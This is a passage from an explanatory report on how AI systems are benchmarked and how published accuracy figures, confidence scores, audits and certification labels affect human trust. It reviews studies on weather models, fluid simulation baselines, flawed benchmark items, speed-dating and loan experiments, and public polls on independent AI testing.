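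Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that AI ensembles did better on record heat and cold, but their advantage on wind faded when records were broken by wider margins or forecasts looked further ahead. Both studies draw their main results from 2022 alone, and neither tested extreme rain. On present evidence, AI ensembles are better at forecasting record heat, but it is still unclear whether they are better at forecasting other extremes.

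### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

Developers of AI weather models have an obvious baseline for comparison, the system that a forecasting centre runs every day. Researchers who use AI to simulate the flow of air or water more generally have to choose their own baseline. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 76 articles that claimed to beat standard methods of solving the equations of fluid motion and found that 60 of them (79 percent) had used a weak baseline.

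They set two rules for a fair comparison. The first is to compare speed at equal accuracy, or accuracy at equal speed. Suppose a standard program takes 512 seconds to simulate a flow on a fine two-dimensional grid. If the grid is eight times coarser in both directions and the time steps are eight times longer, the program does 512 ($8^3$) times less work and takes one second. An AI program that takes two seconds and is as accurate as the coarse run is 256 times faster than the fine run, but half as fast as the standard program at the same accuracy.

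The second rule is to compare the AI with an efficient standard method. McGreivy and Hakim repeated the comparisons from ten articles, using stronger baselines, and in seven the standard method then beat the AI. They mostly chose well-known articles on simple problems, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field. The three AI programs that the standard method didn't beat included the one from the most cited article in the review.

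These results can be explained without dishonesty. Choosing the best standard method takes experience that an AI specialist may lack, and the review also found signs that negative results go unpublished. Only 4 of the 82 articles that compared speeds reported that the AI did worse. Articles with fair baselines also tended to report smaller gains, so larger claimed gains deserve more suspicion.

McGreivy has since applied the lesson to AI for science in general. He compared relying on developers' own criteria to letting drug companies decide whether their products should go on sale, in a remark to *Nature* quoted in CJR's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025).

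### Fields without a thermometer

Specialists in other fields, such as the mathematicians behind First Proof, have begun to write tests too. Journalists have a harder task because they often have no agreed answer to check against. In the summer of 2025 a team at Northwestern University asked 23 journalists what a benchmark for news should cover. They settled on six uses, including summarising, background research and fact-checking. But newsrooms want different things from a summary, a public set of test documents could expose confidential material, and good testing costs money.

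CJR recommends that newsrooms also test AI tools on their own work, because a general claim may not hold for that work. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 as better at visual reasoning. In CJR's tests, the model was slightly better than before at identifying when, where and by whom a photograph was taken, but the investigative group Bellingcat found GPT-5 much worse than an older OpenAI model at identifying where.

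Careful testing is also slow. CASP takes place every two years, and the October studies of record heat mainly used forecasts for 2022. Zhang and colleagues published their results on 29 April 2026, less than two weeks before ECMWF retired two of the three AI models they had tested.

Specialists' tests can also contain mistakes. For Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), researchers looked for questions that an unusual number of models got wrong, had a language model screen them, and passed the suspicious ones to human reviewers. Across nine popular benchmarks, 84 percent of the flagged questions turned out to be flawed. One benchmark, for example, accepted "$5" but rejected "5 dollars". The researchers estimate that up to one in twenty of all questions is invalid. Even so, correcting one benchmark moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third lowest to second place.

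*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger audit that found more problems. An AI agent inspected 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major faults in 25.7 percent of them. The rate was 13 percent in mathematics but about 42 percent in medicine and in AI safety. The audit also counted unclear instructions and missing tools, which may not produce odd scores, so its rate is expected to be higher than Stanford's.

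The auditing agent makes mistakes too. Human reviewers fully confirmed 73 percent of a sample of 56 major faults it reported, and if that held for the whole audit, the rate would fall to about 19 percent. But in a separate check, the agent missed 7 of 21 problems that one benchmark's maintainers had already identified.

Wang and colleagues think expertise causes some of the faults. Specialists take background knowledge for granted, so they leave out information that others need to solve the task. A second specialist might not notice the omission either. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the Stanford researchers, wants benchmark makers to keep correcting their tests after publication. Koyejo says most of them agree that tests should be more reliable but are often reluctant to commit to the upkeep.

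## Experiments and surveys on what changes trust

In the cases so far, it has been hard to tell whether a published score changed anyone's trust, because users were also learning from experience, colleagues and the news. Experiments can separate these influences. Researchers show everyone the same AI system, vary only what they tell each person about it, and record who follows its advice.

### Five descriptions of the same model

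In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked people recruited online to guess the outcomes of real speed dates. Each participant read how one dater had rated another for qualities such as attractiveness and sincerity, and guessed whether the first dater wanted to see the second again. Participants then saw a machine learning model's prediction and could keep or change their answer. The researchers chose speed dating partly because guessing the outcomes takes no special expertise.

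In the first experiment, 1,994 people each made 40 of these guesses. The researchers told some of them that the model had been right for 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent of the daters in an earlier test, and gave the rest no figure. All the figures were true, and every group saw the same predictions, because the researchers had built four models that scored differently in the earlier test but agreed about these 40 dates. Halfway through, everyone saw their own score and learned that the model had got 80 percent of the first 20 dates right.

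Yin and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted the model and measured how often those who disagreed with it switched to its answer. Before the feedback, people who had been told the model was 90 or 95 percent accurate trusted it more on both measures. Those who had been told 60 or 70 percent behaved much like those who had been given no figure.

He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) report in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* that advertising a very high accuracy modestly increased how often people agreed with an AI system. People's final answers matched the model's predictions about 75 percent of the time when they saw no accuracy figure, and about 80 percent of the time when they saw one of two high figures.

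The stated figure accounted for only 6.1 percent of the variation in how often people switched before they saw the model's score, and 1.4 percent afterwards. Paying some participants ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

Two further experiments, with 757 and 1,042 people, changed the score that people saw halfway through.

| Stated accuracies compared | Score people then saw | Effect of the stated figure afterwards |
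|---|---|---|
| None, 60, 70, 90 or 95% | 80% | Smaller than before |
| 60% or 90% | 100% | Still clear |
| 60% or 90% | 55% | None detected |
| 50% or 90% | 55, 80 or 100% | Still clear |

Once people had seen the model score 55 percent, it no longer seemed to matter whether they had been told its accuracy was 60 or 90 percent. Yin and colleagues conclude that the stated figure then has at most a very small effect. But when they compared 50 with 90 percent, the stated figure affected trust even among people who had seen the model do badly. A large enough difference in stated accuracy can apparently still matter after a poor performance, although the score people saw affected their trust whichever figure they had been told.

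### When a model falls far short

Agreement with the model rose in every group after participants saw it score 80 percent, even among those who had been told 90 or 95 percent. Yin and colleagues looked for an explanation and found that people seemed to compare the model's score with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model on the first 20 dates, so almost everyone had a reason to follow it more.

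The second experiment produced one exception, among people who were told the model was 90 percent accurate and then saw it score 55 percent. Those who had themselves scored below 55 percent should have started following the model more, but they didn't clearly do so. Their agreement with it rose by 1.7 percentage points, their switching fell by 1.2 points, and their self-reported trust fell by about a third of a point on a ten-point scale. None of these changes was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the gap between the model's stated and actual accuracy offset the effect of seeing it do better than they had.

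Real products can have gaps like this. In independent testing on general-purpose text, Workado's AI detector scored 45 percentage points below its advertised accuracy. If the pattern is real, a company that exaggerates this much may not gain the trust its product would otherwise have earned by outperforming its users. But the evidence for the pattern is weak, because the researchers noticed it only afterwards and trust may have risen by too little for their sample to show it.

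The participants also had no reason to suspect dishonesty. They read that "we previously evaluated this model", so the people who built the model had also tested it. No participant received a figure from an outside tester, so the experiment cannot show whether the source of the figure mattered.

An advertised figure may influence people for longer outside the laboratory. The participants saw the model's exact score, but a doctor who uses a sepsis alert doesn't, and the programmers in METR's trial couldn't tell that AI was slowing them down.

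Twenty tasks are also too few to judge a model reliably. If a model is right 80 percent of the time, about 9 percent of users will see it score 65 percent or lower on their first 20 tasks by chance. Yin and colleagues warn that these users may reject an accurate model, and recommend that designers explain how uncertain small samples are. They also recommend that people try a task themselves before using a model, so that they know how good they are at it. A law firm could have its lawyers answer old research questions before it buys a tool.

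### Confidence scores

Many AI systems can attach a confidence score to each answer. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) tested whether people would pay more attention to these scores than to an overall accuracy figure. They repeated the speed-dating task with 1,224 people, who heard that the model was 60 or 90 percent accurate and then saw it predict correctly 55 or 95 percent of the time. The model's confidence in its predictions was between 50 and 80 percent for some participants and between 80 and 100 percent for the others.

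The next table shows the differences between groups after the feedback, in standard deviations. With a difference of 0.19, a person chosen at random from the higher group would switch more often than one from the lower group about 55 percent of the time. With a difference of 0.75, the figure is about 70 percent.

| | Stated 90% rather than 60% | Observed 95% rather than 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the predictions are right | 0.27 | 0.45 |
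| Agreement with the model | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switching to the model's answer | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | 0.10 | 0.77 |

The comparison slightly favors the observed scores, because they were 40 points apart and the stated scores only 30. Per ten points, the observed score still had about three times as much effect on switching as the stated score (0.19 against 0.06).

High confidence scores made people believe more strongly that the model's predictions were right (0.56), but after the feedback they had no noticeable effect on how often people followed the model. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat an accuracy figure as a fact and a confidence score as an estimate. They also suggest that participants may have echoed the confidence score they had just read, because they gave their belief on the same scale of 0 to 1.

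After people received feedback on the model's performance, a stated accuracy of 90 rather than 60 percent made them switch to its prediction more often only if they had seen it score high. This gives a company some reason to be honest, provided that its customers find out how well the product works. Mistakes may also hurt the company, since Rechkemmer and Yin cite earlier research in which an equal number of correct decisions did not fully restore the trust lost through errors.

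### A 75 percent figure that changed nothing

Gaole He and colleagues had 281 people decide whether to approve ten loans. Participants made a decision, saw an AI system's advice and decided again. One group saw only the advice, another also saw that the system was 75 percent accurate, and a third saw both and read a comparison, for instance that the system was about as accurate as a five-day weather forecast or as reliable as French trains are punctual.

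The figure changed neither trust nor reliance to a detectable degree. Following the advice would have helped participants, because the system got seven of the ten loans right while they got 52 percent right on average. Those who read the comparisons decided correctly 48 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for those who saw only the advice and 55 percent for those who also saw the figure. Some participants objected that they knew nothing about French trains, and one found the weather comparison ironic because, in their view, the forecast was usually wrong.

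This result can be reconciled with the speed-dating experiments, where figures of 60 and 70 percent also had about the same effect as no figure, and only figures of 90 percent or more made people follow the model more often. He and colleagues also designed their study to detect a moderate effect, about as large as the biggest one in the first speed-dating experiment, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

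The researchers think people ignored good advice because they overestimated their own skill. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure it. People who were generally inclined to trust automated systems followed the advice more often. The correlation was only 0.28, but this disposition predicted behaviour better than whether someone had seen the accuracy figure.

### Labels from an expert panel

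All these experiments varied the figure but not its source. A survey experiment with 3,002 people came closer to the question of who should do the testing. It found that people rewarded companies for having their AI audited, but valued a company's audit of itself less than an external one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for third-party audits of leading AI companies, cites research from several industries that similarly found people consider an organisation's claims more credible after an audit than when it only reports on itself.

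Most people will never read an audit, so a company might instead show them a certification label, like the ones on organic food. The certificates Papakonstantinou and colleagues proposed for AI would work similarly. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) tested labels in three experiments. Participants read about an invented AI system, such as one that screens job applications, and rated its competence, its good will and their own intention to use it. Some also saw a "trustworthy AI" label, which came in a simple version and a detailed one that listed seven requirements from a European expert group.

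| Participants | Label | Increase in perceived competence (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 128, mostly in Germany | Simple | 0.95 |
| 232, mostly in Germany | Simple | 2.06 |
| The same 232 | Detailed | 2.63 |
| 846, in the UK | Detailed | 0.79 |

The labels worked in all three experiments, but the size of their effect is uncertain. The same simple label had twice the effect in the second experiment as in the first. Both experiments recruited participants through social media and direct messages, so some may have known the researchers or guessed what they hoped to find. The third experiment probably gives the best estimate, because its participants were recruited to match the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. It found the smallest effect, even though it used the detailed label.

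Even the 0.79 may be too high, because people in the third experiment's comparison group read that the system "has not received a certification label", which could have lowered their opinion of it. Ordinary products without a label don't carry such a statement.

The same experiment tested whether a label on one system harms another. Everyone rated two systems, and the second never had a label.

| | Competence, first system | Competence, second system | Intention to use, first system | Intention to use, second system |
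|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system labelled | 5.06 | 3.92 | 4.04 | 3.03 |
| Neither labelled | 4.27 | 4.21 | 3.40 | 3.32 |

People who had seen a label rated the competence of the unlabelled system 0.29 points lower than people who hadn't, a loss more than a third as large as the labelled system's gain. The loss doesn't depend on the quality of the unlabelled system, so a small company that can't afford certification could lose customers to a worse certified product. The average intention to use the labelled system was still only at the midpoint of the scale.

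De Almeida and colleagues expected labels to matter more when the stakes were high, but a label helped a system that recommends music about as much as one that screens job applicants. They suggest that people use labels as a shortcut and assume that the certifier has taken the risks into account.

Participants in the third experiment read that a specialised foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system. The researchers never tested a label that a company had awarded to itself, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the outside panel and how much from an official-looking logo with an explanation. The systems were also fictional, so participants never used them, and the label might have raised trust just as much if the certified system had worked badly.

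Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues surveyed 2,000 Americans for *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* and found that an election audit's findings mattered much less to voters than how officials carried it out, unless it uncovered exceptionally large errors. If people react to AI audits in the same way, a respectable auditor could reassure them even when the results are mediocre. The comparison is loose because an election audit checks one count and most voters want to know only whether the right person won, while a buyer of AI software needs to know how often it fails.

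### What makes a company look trustworthy

In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) studied trust in companies rather than systems. In February 2024, 600 people in Singapore each rated 40 short descriptions of companies, and the researchers analyzed only the last 27. Each description combined five features, each with three possible levels. The table shows how many points a better level of each feature added to a company's trust rating.

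| Feature | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations of how the AI works | None | Selective: +0.87 | Full: +1.82 |
| Attitude to society | No vision of the benefits, ignores feedback | Vision of the benefits, ignores feedback: +0.69 | Vision of the benefits, uses feedback: +1.52 |
| Standards | The company's own | National: +0.47 | International: +0.62 |
| Performance | Copes with standard conditions | Also some complex ones: +0.12 | Also many complex ones: +0.14 |
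| Training data | A little public data | A lot of public data: +0.43 | A little purpose-made data: +0.02 |

A company at the lowest level on every feature would get about 2.9 points, and one at the highest level on every feature about 7.0.

People preferred outside standards to a company's own, but full explanations mattered to them about three times as much. Prissé and colleagues note that the descriptions didn't promise explanations an ordinary person could understand, so the willingness to explain seems to have been enough. That is encouraging for companies that publish their methods, as Texas required Pieces to do for its advertised metrics. But customers could also come to trust a company because it published a long technical report that few of them can check.

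The researchers think performance had little effect because people assumed the technology would be good enough for their ordinary needs. The descriptions encouraged that assumption, since even the lowest-performing technology could do its job in standard conditions. Nobody rated a company whose product often failed, so the result doesn't show that people care more about how an AI's maker communicates than about whether the AI works.

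Following an outside standard is also different from passing an outside test, because a company can say that it follows international guidelines and still be the only one checking whether it does. The study supports the idea that people are wary when companies set their own rules, but it didn't cover who should do the testing.

Yin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward had people choose between algorithms for predicting whether offenders would commit another crime. The amount of training data, the source of the algorithm and its stated accuracy influenced people's choices most. "Source" here means where the algorithm came from, not where the accuracy figure came from.

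### Who the public wants to do the testing

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 72 percent of Americans said independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, 48 percent said the government should, and 37 percent said each company should. The shares add up to 157 percent, so many people chose more than one tester. People can want both independent and company testing, and most researchers who criticise company benchmarks recommend both. Only 16 percent of respondents thought each company should be allowed to write its own rules.

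Republican voters gave similar answers in a poll that The Hill reported in *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). Seventy-one percent wanted mandatory testing, 17 percent preferred voluntary testing by companies, and 12 percent would release AI without testing it first. The poll came from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group. Its wording combined whether tests should be compulsory with who should run them, so someone who wanted compulsory tests but didn't mind companies running them had no obvious answer to choose.

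These majorities look less solid when a poll lets people say they don't know. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports a June 2026 survey that asked 1,690 American adults whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe. Thirty percent chose the government and 14 percent chose Anthropic, but 56 percent said they didn't know enough about the situation. Forty-three percent thought the rules that AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Another 15 percent saw both motives equally, and a third said they didn't have enough information to judge.

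Most people who have an opinion seem to distrust companies as judges of their own products, and many others haven't formed an opinion. Verasight's question about safety offered only the government and the company as choices. In Gallup's poll, which included independent experts, the experts led the government by 24 points, so leaving them out may make the government look more popular than it is.

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), of the research organisation RAND, surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 for *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. Asked how important it is for a responsible entity to monitor the most capable AI systems, 78 percent rated it six or more out of ten, and 48 percent rated it ten. The examples of a responsible entity in the question were the government and non-profit organisations, but not companies, which may have made it easier to agree.

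The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" these systems. The most common answer was "none of the above", which the researchers treat as having no opinion, although it could also mean distrust of everyone on the list. Among the named options, people favoured partnerships between several countries or between government and business.

People who cared more about monitoring were less likely to choose private firms. Someone who rated its importance at ten rather than six had an estimated 2.3 times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" ($e^{4 \times 0.208}$), and about a third lower odds of choosing private firms ($e^{-4 \times 0.097} \approx 0.68$). However, someone might trust a company to run an AI system but not to test it.

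The preference also exists outside the United States. In a survey experiment in seven countries, people generally preferred public oversight of AI to self-regulation by companies. But neither that experiment nor the polls included a question about whether people had heard of a misleading benchmark, so people who distrust AI companies because of privacy scandals or fear of unemployment could have given the same answers.

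### From online volunteers to specialists

The participants in these studies were mostly online volunteers, and none were recruited for their professional expertise. The speed-dating and loan studies paid a few dollars or pounds for a task where a mistake harmed nobody. The median participant in the 2022 speed-dating experiment finished in about 17 minutes. A doctor, by contrast, may use one piece of software for years, and a wrong decision can kill a patient.

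Expertise could also reverse some of the results. In the first speed-dating experiment, trust rose after the feedback, apparently because almost everyone had done worse than the model. If a legal research tool gets 80 percent of questions right, a student who gets 60 percent right should trust it more after seeing both scores, but a lawyer who gets 90 percent right should trust it less, even if the tool's maker had advertised that score. Only 68 people in the speed-dating experiment matched or beat the model, too few to tell how specialists would react.

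Another weakness of the label and company studies is that they recorded only what people said. Rechkemmer and Yin found that a high confidence score changed what people believed about a prediction but did not reliably change whether they followed it. A label could likewise make an AI system seem more competent without making anyone use it. Trust and use can even move in opposite directions, as when programmers used AI tools more in 2025 than in 2024 but trusted them less.

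A better experiment would give doctors the same diagnostic tool and the same accuracy figure, but tell half of them that the maker had tested it and the other half that an independent hospital had. It would then record how often each group followed the tool's advice on real cases. To study the effect of a misleading test, the researchers could later tell some doctors that the maker had left out its worst results. That would separate lost trust in the company's honesty from disappointment with the tool.

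Such an experiment would need a lot of doctors. If the source of the figure mattered about as much as the figure itself did in Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment (0.19 standard deviations), researchers who wanted an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect would need about 430 people in each group:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.19^2} \approx 434.$$

The survey about when to start antibiotics for sepsis had 153 clinicians. If they were divided into two groups, a difference between the groups would have to be at least about 0.45 standard deviations, more than twice as large, to have the same chance of being detected.
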